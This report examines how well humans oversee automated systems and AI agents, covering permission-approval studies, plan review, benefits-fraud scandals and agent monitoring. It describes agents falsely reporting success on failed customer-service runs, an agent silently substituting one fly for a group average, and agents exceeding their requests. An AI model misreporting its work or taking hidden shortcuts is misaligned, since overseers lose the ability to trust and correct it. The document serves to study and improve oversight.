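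In one experiment, automation bias affected even very experienced radiologists, though less than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

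A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of either problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests, and the company's August 2026 figure is 97%. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer also approves 97%. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. An agency should therefore not treat 500 approvals in a row as proof that an agent no longer needs a reviewer. To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, someone has to send them a request they ought to reject.

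### The study of 1,053 testers

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text of the request changed, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and Anthropic compared the answers with the decisions of its automatic check, software that allows or blocks each action in place of a human reviewer.

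The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the automatic check blocked 937 (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed only 6 that they blocked.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the check could stop a command, together they would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. The check alone achieved 89.0%, so the person added little more than half a percentage point. People stopped about 5% of the 116 commands that the check missed, compared with about 15% of the 937 that it caught. The commands that the check missed were perhaps harder for people to recognise too, but people stopped only six of them, which is too few to be sure.

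Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different testers, and those who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. Fatigue also cannot explain all the misses, since testers missed about 83% even early on.

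The study has several weaknesses. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results to justify making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects and would lose nothing if a bad command ran, which may have made them less careful than a developer with a live database. The published results also omit how many harmless commands the testers refused. Without that number, the catch rate means little, because a reviewer who rejected every command would catch all the dangerous ones.

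The task was also coding rather than enforcement. A fraud analyst knows the work, answers for mistakes and may have several minutes for each case. No agency should expect exactly 13.6% from its own reviewers, but these weaknesses probably can't fully explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

Willison (2026), an independent developer, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make agents safe. Willison also notes that the check would have let 11% of the harmful commands through, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim to have blocked attacks that use hidden instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Closing somebody's only bank account is more like such a change than like a routine command.

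### Plans instead of single actions

Defenders of human approval can reply that the testers failed because the requests were bad. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in real products show a raw command on a single line, the format that gives users the least information for a decision. Claude Code users respond differently when asked to approve a plan, rejecting 39% of plans compared with 3% of single actions.

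A plan is easier to question than a single action because it states what the agent is trying to achieve. A reviewer who reads "Close every account that shares an address with a confirmed fraudster" can object that 300 students share the address of a hall of residence. If the agent instead sends 300 separate requests, the reviewer may miss the problem each time. Developers also expect to do their checking at the planning stage. Those in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) put more effort into the plan so that they would have less to supervise later, and some had the agent ask them for missing details before it started.

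But users may reject a sound plan because they prefer another method or have changed their minds, so the 39% does not measure how many bad plans they catch. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) measured that more directly. In the study, 248 people worked on six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, booking a repair and setting an alarm, with an agent that wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the six plans had flaws. Most people who saw the plan but could not edit it trusted it whether or not it was flawed. Only 3% to 21% of them distrusted a flawed plan, depending on the task and group, and 81% to 97% trusted a sound one.

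Other participants could edit the plans. The plan for exchanging currency put two transactions into one step, and the agent then left one of them out. Nobody who had to accept that plan got the right result, while 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. Editing made the three sound plans worse, lowering their average quality from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale. He and colleagues conclude that a plausible plan can mislead people into trusting an agent that is wrong.

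An agent can also make mistakes while carrying out a good plan. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed inside their permitted workspace but did more than anyone had asked. An organisation could check the work at a few points along the way, and *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing those points. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a ten-step task without error only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Checking every step is slow, but if the only check comes at the end, the agent may have to redo everything that followed an early mistake. The method picks the checkpoints that give the shortest expected total time, based on the agent's accuracy and how long it takes to confirm a step, find an error and redo the work.

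In a trial with 48 people, these checkpoints cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, compared with one check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early but added 4.5% when it came late. Zhou and colleagues measured speed, not the share of errors people caught, and their method assumes that the agent can redo a wrong step. Some enforcement steps can't be undone, so a check has to come before each of those, even if the timing model would put it elsewhere.

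### Evidence that does not come from the agent

An agent's summary of its own work can repeat the mistake the reviewer is supposed to find. Hossain and colleagues built an approval screen that relies instead on a separate recorder, which logs what the agent did and which data went into each file. In the invoice example, the screen shows the user's original restriction, word for word, and then shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and is about to send it to the auditor. Each statement links to the logged events behind it, and the reviewer decides whether the restriction has been broken.

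In a test of the screen, 80 volunteers each used one of four versions and made 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests would have broken the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
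| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The catch rate rose from 45% to about 76%, which strongly supports the view that bad requests cause bad approvals. Most of the improvement came from simply giving reviewers the facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but the adjusted improvement over the plain log was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.8 points worse to 19.7 points better. When the breach depended on a chain of several steps, the new screen gave no advantage, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either version.

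Reviewers with more evidence also refused more legitimate requests, which matters more when violations are rare. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 account closures, of which 10 are wrong. At the rates in the bottom row of the table, the reviewer would stop about 8 of the 10 wrong closures and refuse about 140 of the 990 correct ones. Real reviewers may not sustain these rates when bad requests are rare, because they have less reason to stay alert than people who expect half of all requests to be bad.

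More information about an agent's work does not always help people catch its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 people. In one task, the agent had to compare the price of an aquarium's annual passes with that of daily tickets. In six runs it could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six people noticed. In the next study, people recognised 39% of wrong results when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process had looked reasonable. In the last study, a new display helped people find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they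 missed an error.

A request to close an account should therefore focus on whether the case meets the conditions for closure. It could list the two independent complaints that the company's rules require, link to both originals and mark any condition for which the system found no evidence. A long account of how thoroughly the agent searched may reassure the reviewer without helping them judge the case. Checking must also be quick, because according to *AI Watchdog* (2026), five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

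Reviewers take shortcuts when checking is hard. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that some treated passed tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. A fraud analyst could similarly treat a green "identity verified" label as proof that the account holder is innocent, although verifying someone's identity doesn't show whether they stole the money.

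### The reviewer's own judgement first

If the agent's recommendation sways reviewers, the system can withhold it until they have recorded their own view. The analyst would see the transactions, choose between closing the account, freezing it and leaving it alone, and only then learn what the agent proposes. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment that tested this sequence with trainee teachers, who chose instructional plans for classroom scenarios and explained why. Those who judged first were less likely to copy misleading AI advice and gave more accurate answers. The benefit appeared mainly when the advice was wrong.

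Early judgements can also make people stubborn. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists were reluctant to accept AI suggestions that contradicted their initial assessments, whether the suggestions were right or wrong. Clear automation bias occurred at a rate of only about 7%. Time pressure did not make it more frequent but seemed to make it more severe. An analyst who has already decided that an account is innocent may likewise dismiss good evidence the agent found.

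The evidence is less encouraging for decisions closer to enforcement. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-person study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions that tested three measures meant to make people think for themselves. All three failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Judging first is therefore worth trying in serious cases where a reviewer can form a view from the file within a few minutes. If the agent has searched 200 records, the reviewer would have to repeat the search or guess.

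### Test cases and limits on workload

An organisation can test its reviewers by planting known errors in the queue, as Anthropic did with its participants. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this as a routine check on human oversight, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a test case should take a break, change task or be retrained. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct ratings. They caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest.

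The experts often recognised an error without acting on it. They revised 21% of their own ratings when the AI's rating was wrong, hardly more than the 17% they revised when it was right. A test in a fraud team should therefore record whether the analyst stopped the account closure, not just whether they noted doubts in the case file. The test also needs enough cases. An analyst who catches 10 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate between about 30% and 70%, so a manager would learn more from the whole team's results than from one person's monthly score.

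Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that a measure loses its value once people work towards it. Analysts who know their bonus depends on catching fakes may reject more genuine closures or learn what the fakes look like. Planted cases reveal inattention, but neither *EduPanel* nor Anthropic's study tested whether they correct it.

Limiting the number of cases per hour deals with fatigue more directly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises organisations to set a maximum load for each reviewer and level of risk. When the queue exceeds it, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. This advice is not the result of a trial. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study suggests that shorter sessions would help but would not be enough, because a rested reviewer who catches 17% still misses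 five dangerous commands in six.

Cutting the number of requests has the same limitation. *Approve What, Exactly?* simulated sessions in which each request made the next approval more likely, and found that fewer requests help only if the important ones remain. The rate of fatigue was an assumption, but the conclusion is hard to dispute, since a team that halves its requests by dropping the rare, difficult ones makes its reviewers' work easier but leaves the approval step useless.

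Standing permissions can more safely replace routine requests if they are narrow. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested this with 16 people. Only 3 said that they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. The ordinary button gave the agent unrestricted use of a tool, while the new version gave permission only within a specific boundary, so a careless click did less damage. A fraud team could give an agent standing permission to extend freezes by one day on accounts that receive no wages, but still require it to request approval for every permanent closure.

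The remaining requests still take time to read. If each took 33 seconds, as it did for Hossain and colleagues' participants, one reviewer working without a pause would need more than 18 hours to decide the 2,000 closures an agent might propose in a day. A company with two analysts should make the agent propose fewer closures, and should keep the other accounts frozen only as long as it can justify holding their owners' money.

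## How human review has worked in public enforcement

Nearly all the commands that a coding agent submits for approval are harmless, so a reviewer who approves by habit is usually right. But in fraud detection for public benefits, a reviewer who habitually agrees with the software will usually be wrong if most of the people it flags are honest.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a benefits agency runs fraud-detection software on one million claimants, 1% of whom are committing fraud. The software flags 90% of those committing fraud and 5% of the honest claimants.

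| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing fraud | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 58,500 people flagged, 49,500, or about 85%, are honest. Honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 99 to 1, so 5% of them is a much larger group than 90% of the fraudsters. A flag therefore raises the chance that a claimant is committing fraud from 1% to about 15%, which is a good reason to open a file but not to stop someone's payments. Even if the software flagged only 1% of honest claimants, it would still flag 9,900 of them along with the 9,000 people committing fraud.

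A reviewer who judged every case correctly would therefore overturn about 85% of the software's flags. Automation bias makes this unlikely, because the reviewer would have to contradict the software in most cases, often with nothing in the file to prove the claimant honest. If reviewers confirmed every real fraud but cleared only half of the honest claimants it flagged, the agency would penalise 24,750 honest people and 9,000 dishonest ones.

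Careful review also takes a lot of staff time. At half an hour per case, reviewing 58,500 flags would take 29,250 hours, or a year's work for about 18 people. At five minutes per case, three people could review them all in a year, but five minutes is rarely enough to reach an employer and ask which weeks somebody worked.

### Michigan: fraud findings with and without an investigator

From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraud and assess penalties. MiDAS decided some cases without staff and referred others to an investigator. The agency later reviewed the fraud findings that claimants had not appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

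| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| An investigator, after a referral by the computer | 22,589 | 44% |

These cases involved 49,910 people. In total the agency overturned 43,928 findings, about 70%, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). The 93% error rate often quoted for MiDAS comes from an earlier, partial review, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. That rate applied to about 22,000 cases that the computer had decided alone, according to the Associated Press (2017).

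Findings that involved an investigator were wrong 44% of the time, compared with 85% for those the computer made alone, but 44% is still a very high error rate for accusations of fraud. The comparison also cannot show how many mistakes the investigators stopped, because the review left out everyone they had cleared. Suppose they received the same mix of cases that the computer decided alone, with 85 wrong accusations in every 100, and upheld all 15 sound ones. They must then have cleared about 73 of the 85 to reach a 44% error rate. But the computer may have referred stronger cases to them, in which case they could have cleared hardly anyone and had the same error rate.

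The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reversed 47.5% of the first 14,454 cases with staff involvement. In 72% of these reversals, the agency had originally averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. For example, someone might work for the first six weeks of a quarter, lose the job and claim benefits for the other seven. Averaging spreads the six weeks' wages over all thirteen, so the claimant appears to have worked while claiming. An investigator who relied on the average would repeat the computer's mistake, however carefully they read the file. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging.

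In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), these cases had supposedly already included contact with the claimant, so that contact had evidently not brought out the facts. In 5% of the reversals, there had been no overpayment. Fraud requires an overpayment, so a reviewer should catch this mistake without special insight.

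In most of the cases that the agency reversed in its full review, claimants had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The difference mattered because Michigan law set penalties of 400% for fraud.

In addition to the penalties, some people lost their homes, had part of their wages seized or went bankrupt, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). When claimants challenged the accusations, their lawyers found that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence. The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding $20.8 million, and in January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people.

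The agency ended computer-only fraud findings in August 2015, and the state later passed a law requiring human verification of fraud findings against claimants. The law deals with only part of the problem, since 44% of the cases that already had an investigator were reversed.

### Australia's Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Australia made a similar averaging mistake on a larger scale in Robodebt. The welfare department took a person's yearly income from tax records and divided it by 26 to estimate their fortnightly income, as Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* explains. If this estimate differed from what the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt.

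*Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who reported to the official inquiry, points out that the method assumed steady earnings all year. This was particularly unlikely for students. For example, a student might earn 1,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then stop work and claim benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging spreads the 13,000 dollars over 26 fortnights, so the student appears to have concealed 500 dollars in every fortnight on benefits.

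The department sent debt notices to 526,000 people. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme claimed 1.73 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, concluded that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules of the Social Security Act, according to a summary by the country's financial regulator, APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

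To correct a debt raised by Robodebt, an official would have needed payslips or bank records and permission to reject the averaged income. An official who saw only the averaged income would probably have approved the same debt. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* took the commission's main message to be that there should have been a human in the loop, which is therefore only partly convincing.

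Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, did have that permission, and they repeatedly ruled against income averaging. But the scheme continued until 2019, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes. The tribunal could correct the debt of a person who appealed, but the department went on averaging everyone else's income.

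The Australian government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019 and reduced the affected debts to zero the next year, according to a summary of the final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reported that the commission recommended a body to monitor automated decisions across government. By June 2026, when a court approved the country's largest class action settlement, the scheme had cost the government more than 2.4 billion dollars, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

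In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority's risk model counted the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of possible fraud. An official had to check each high-risk application by hand but received no explanation of why it had scored highly. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues include the case among the scandals in which automated systems led to discrimination in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, citing Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*.

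An official who knows only that an application is suspicious may keep looking until they find an error. Under the strict Dutch rules, a family could have to repay a whole year's benefit because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Tens of thousands of parents faced such demands, and many fell deep into debt. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Human review did not protect these families, because officials could treat an error unrelated to fraud as confirmation of a suspicion based partly on nationality.

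### Arrests after facial recognition matches

Police use of facial recognition explicitly depends on human checking. The software compares a suspect's picture with a collection of photographs and returns likely matches. Officers are supposed to find other evidence before they arrest anyone.

In July 2025, police arrested Angela Lipps at her home in Tennessee for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. In *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, Vagle (2026) recounts how facial recognition software had picked her out from billions of photographs collected from the internet. She spent more than five months in jail, first in Tennessee and then in Fargo, before a judge dismissed the charges on 24 December. Lipps had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, and an ordinary investigation would have found it before the arrest.

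The software's manufacturer said that trained officers must corroborate its results independently. Police in West Fargo admitted "a few errors", including relying on a partner agency's use of AI, and changed their AI policy. It remains unclear how much checking anyone did between the match and the warrant.

Vagle cites several similar reports. In August 2025, the news site Futurism described a New York arrest in which police relied on a match even though the man looked very different from the suspect. In March 2026, a television station in Orlando, Florida, reported that police there had arrested the wrong man after a match. The Washington Post had reported in January 2025 that police forces were ignoring their own standards for using these matches. There is no count of the matches that officers checked and rejected, so these cases do not give an error rate. They do show that a person can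 be wrongly imprisoned for months despite a written requirement to corroborate a match.

The base-rate problem from the fraud example applies here too. Billions of photographs will include many people who look like any given suspect, and the suspect may not be among them. An officer who compares the two faces by eye mostly repeats the software's test, because the software chose the photograph for its resemblance. Checking phone records or work schedules, or calling the person's family, can turn up evidence against the match that a second look at the face can't.

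### Child-welfare screeners who overrode faulty scores

The best evidence that officials can correct a machine comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that calculates a risk score from 1 to 20 for each case. If the score for a child's risk of being removed from home is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and workers need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

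A technical fault then caused the tool to miscalculate some scores, for example by entering zero for parts of a family's history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study how workers responded to wrong scores. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with those shown to workers, using data on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

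The workers did take the tool into account. They still investigated about 45% of reports, but more of those had high scores. Among cases that the recalculated scores would have labelled "mandatory", the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Workers also noticed when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Even when the tool displayed a removal score more than 12 points too low, they were as likely to investigate a truly high-risk case as one that carried the mandatory label. The findings of the investigations supported these decisions. Among investigated families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, but for only 15% of the others.

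Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. They investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label and 57% of those that had received it by mistake. Outside the highest band, De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no comparably clear correction of inflated scores. This is a serious limitation for enforcement, where an inflated score corresponds to a false accusation.

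However, an investigation may have been justified even if the label was mistaken. A worker might have heard something alarming on the call, and some of these families probably had real problems. De-Arteaga and colleagues also mention an earlier study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations with clerical errors. For violent offences, the judges tended to accept recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and to discount those that were mistakenly harsh. Reviewers do not always correct errors in the same direction more readily, so an agency needs to measure both harsh and lenient errors.

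The Allegheny study looked back at real decisions, so it could not test why the workers did well. Another limitation is that most of the scoring errors were small. The study's advantage is that the workers were deciding about real children, whereas laboratory participants know that nobody will suffer if they get a case wrong.

### When reviewers add their own bias

People may also accept or reject a machine's advice for bad reasons. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked people in the Netherlands to judge teachers using a prediction that contradicted other evidence. Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more than a human expert's, so the researchers found no automation bias. In a second experiment, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from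 an algorithm or an expert.

They called this pattern selective adherence. It did not appear when they repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. They suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, this alertness might fade as officials forget the scandal, though a single repetition cannot rule out other explanations.

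The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment on whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and decide how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train AI models that recommended whom to hire or lend to. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" models used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

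The researchers then recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the chosen applicant had completed more addition problems or repaid more money. One group had no AI, another had a fair AI, and the third had a generic AI and a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women, but the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians, despite the warning.

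The professionals ignored much of the AI's advice, so automation bias in its usual sense does not explain the result. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more if they had always followed the AI. A reviewer can therefore reject much sound advice and still let a machine's bias affect the final decisions. The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, about as much with an AI as without one.

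The study covered hiring and lending, and its participants could gain or lose only a few euros, so the effects may differ in size for tax audits or benefit checks. It is still strong evidence against assuming that a reviewer will filter out discrimination. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient and may perpetuate discrimination. An agency that removes nationality from a model, as the Dutch tax authority could have done, prevents a bias that its officials might otherwise pass on.

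### Information, time, authority and the cost of disagreeing

The Allegheny workers could correct the score because they had evidence independent of it. They heard the call themselves and could open the county's records on the family, so when the tool wrongly entered a zero for past contact with child welfare, they could still read the correct history. Michigan's investigators often had only quarterly wage figures, which could not show which weeks a claimant had worked.

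Independent evidence seems to have mattered more than an explanation of the score. Neither the Allegheny tool nor the Dutch system gave an explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of the Allegheny tool's inputs might have helped workers notice the fault, but might also have led them to think they did not need to check the original records.

Reviewers also need enough time to use the evidence and the skill to interpret it. The Allegheny workers had time to inspect the records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt whether people hired after its introduction would do as well. An agency could preserve this skill by regularly giving staff some cases without a score. But extra time doesn't help if nobody is assigned to check. Lipps was in jail for months, long enough for somebody to establish where she had been on the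 day of the fraud.

Reviewers need authority over the rule as well as the individual case. An Allegheny worker who distrusted a score could decline an investigation with a supervisor's approval, which was enough because the faulty scores differed from case to case. In Michigan and Australia, the same faulty calculation produced thousands of accusations. Correcting them one at a time would have taken years, so reviewers needed a way to have the calculation suspended. Karanicolas recommends that agencies plan for failing systems so that they are willing to retire one that does not work. For example, a benefits agency could stop issuing all new debts of one type once reviewers have overturned a fixed number for the same reason.

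Disagreeing with the system is also often risky for the reviewer. An official who clears a claimant may have to justify the decision if the claimant turns out to be a fraudster, but may never hear again about a false accusation they confirmed. Employers add to this pressure. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

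The agency may gain from errors. Michigan's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to a legislative estimate cited by MIRS News Service. A manager whose budget benefits from fraud findings has little reason to ask why staff overturn so few of them, though this does not prove that anyone kept MiDAS running for the money.

Requiring a supervisor's approval also makes a decision harder for a reviewer to make, and agencies can choose which decisions need it. Allegheny County required approval to decline a high-risk case, because an overlooked child could be in danger. For benefit fraud, where most flags may be wrong, it makes more sense to let a reviewer clear a claimant with a short note and to require a second signature for a penalty.

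Managers also need to know how often reviewers should overturn flags, or they may mistake a correct overturn rate of 85% for leniency. An agency could have experienced investigators review 200 randomly chosen flagged cases from the original records, without seeing the score. If they found 170 of the claimants honest, the true share of honest claimants among all flagged cases would probably be between 80% and 90%. A team that overturned only 30% of its flags would then be confirming accusations against thousands of honest people.

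## Watching the agent and stepping in

A benefits official who checks a fraud flag before any penalty can wait for an employer to call back. A person on the loop can't delay the action this way, because the agent acts first. Suppose the fraud agent freezes an account at 2 p.m. because fourteen strangers have paid money into it. The account belongs to a teacher who is collecting money for a school trip and whose rent is due to be paid from it at midnight.

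For the rent to go through, a signal about the freeze has to reach the reviewer's screen. The reviewer then has to notice it among the other freezes, recognize that this freeze is a mistake, decide what to do, and lift the freeze before midnight. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, the rent goes through only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). In practice, some of the five steps fail far more often than others.

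*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traced where people fail when they oversee a coding agent. The researchers gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. The agent wrote its code straight into the file, and participants could then read it, test it, edit it or ask for changes. In two of the tasks, the code had a silent fault, which broke a written requirement but passed the automatic test that everyone had to run. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had warned participants that the test covered only basic functions.

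| How far participants got | Tasks with a silent fault (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults by other routes, bringing the total to 28 of 71 (39%). Faults most often went unfixed because participants' checks could not have revealed them. They reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own code. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the billing fault, because the balance should be zero. In five tasks, participants had evidence of the fault but misread it. They recognised the fault but failed to fix it in only four tasks.

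The catch rate ranged from 8% for the hardest fault to 75% for the easiest, so the 39% applies only to these faults. Participants also had an advantage over fraud analysts because the code did not change while they read it.

Agents sometimes report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 runs in which agents handled simulated customer-service requests. In settings where only the agent controlled the outcome, agents reported success in 44% to 52% of failed runs. In a setting where a simulated customer could also check the result, the share was 3%. The settings differed in other ways too, so the customer's check may not explain the whole gap. A fraud agent may write "freeze lifted" when the account is still frozen, so the reviewer's screen should take the status from the account system instead of the agent's messages.

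### What a stop button needs

Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, set out four conditions for overseeing an agent:

- **Knowledge:** the person understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** the person can see and interpret the agent's steps and assumptions as well as its results.
- **Control:** the person can direct the agent, for example by limiting its tools and data or forbidding certain actions.
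- **Intervention:** the person can pause, redirect, reverse or shut down the agent before errors add up.

A stop button provides only the last of these, and it depends on the others. An analyst without knowledge does not realise that the fraud agent tends to mistake group collections for stolen money, so when it freezes an account after fourteen incoming payments, the freeze looks correct. An analyst may know about this weakness but, without observation, see only the line "37 accounts secured" and be unable to tell which of the 37 are collections. Either analyst can only leave the button alone or press it at random, which would also release thieves' accounts.

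An agent in the biology laboratory made an error that someone watching with a stop button would have missed. Its task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the flies. Instead, it used one fly to stand in for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the accepted range and nothing looked wrong during the run. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they went through the record afterwards.

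Showing people everything agents do doesn't mean they can follow it. Passi and Singh describe five agents that exchanged 90 messages while trying to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The messages totalled 7,230 words, or about half an hour's reading. Passi and Singh say builders tend to add buttons and confirmation prompts because these are easier to design than a usable account of what an agent has done.

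The four conditions are a good checklist for finding what a reviewer lacks, though Passi and Singh do not test whether teams that meet all four catch more errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* adds conditions about the reviewer's position, including authority, willingness to act and coordination with other overseers. A reviewer who spots the teacher's account may need a manager's permission to release it, or assume a colleague is already dealing with it. The intervention must also suit the problem, because shutting down the whole agent to release one account would leave every other customer without fraud protection.

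### How attention, understanding and skill fade

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is going on as an automated system becomes more capable, so they are least prepared when they are most needed.

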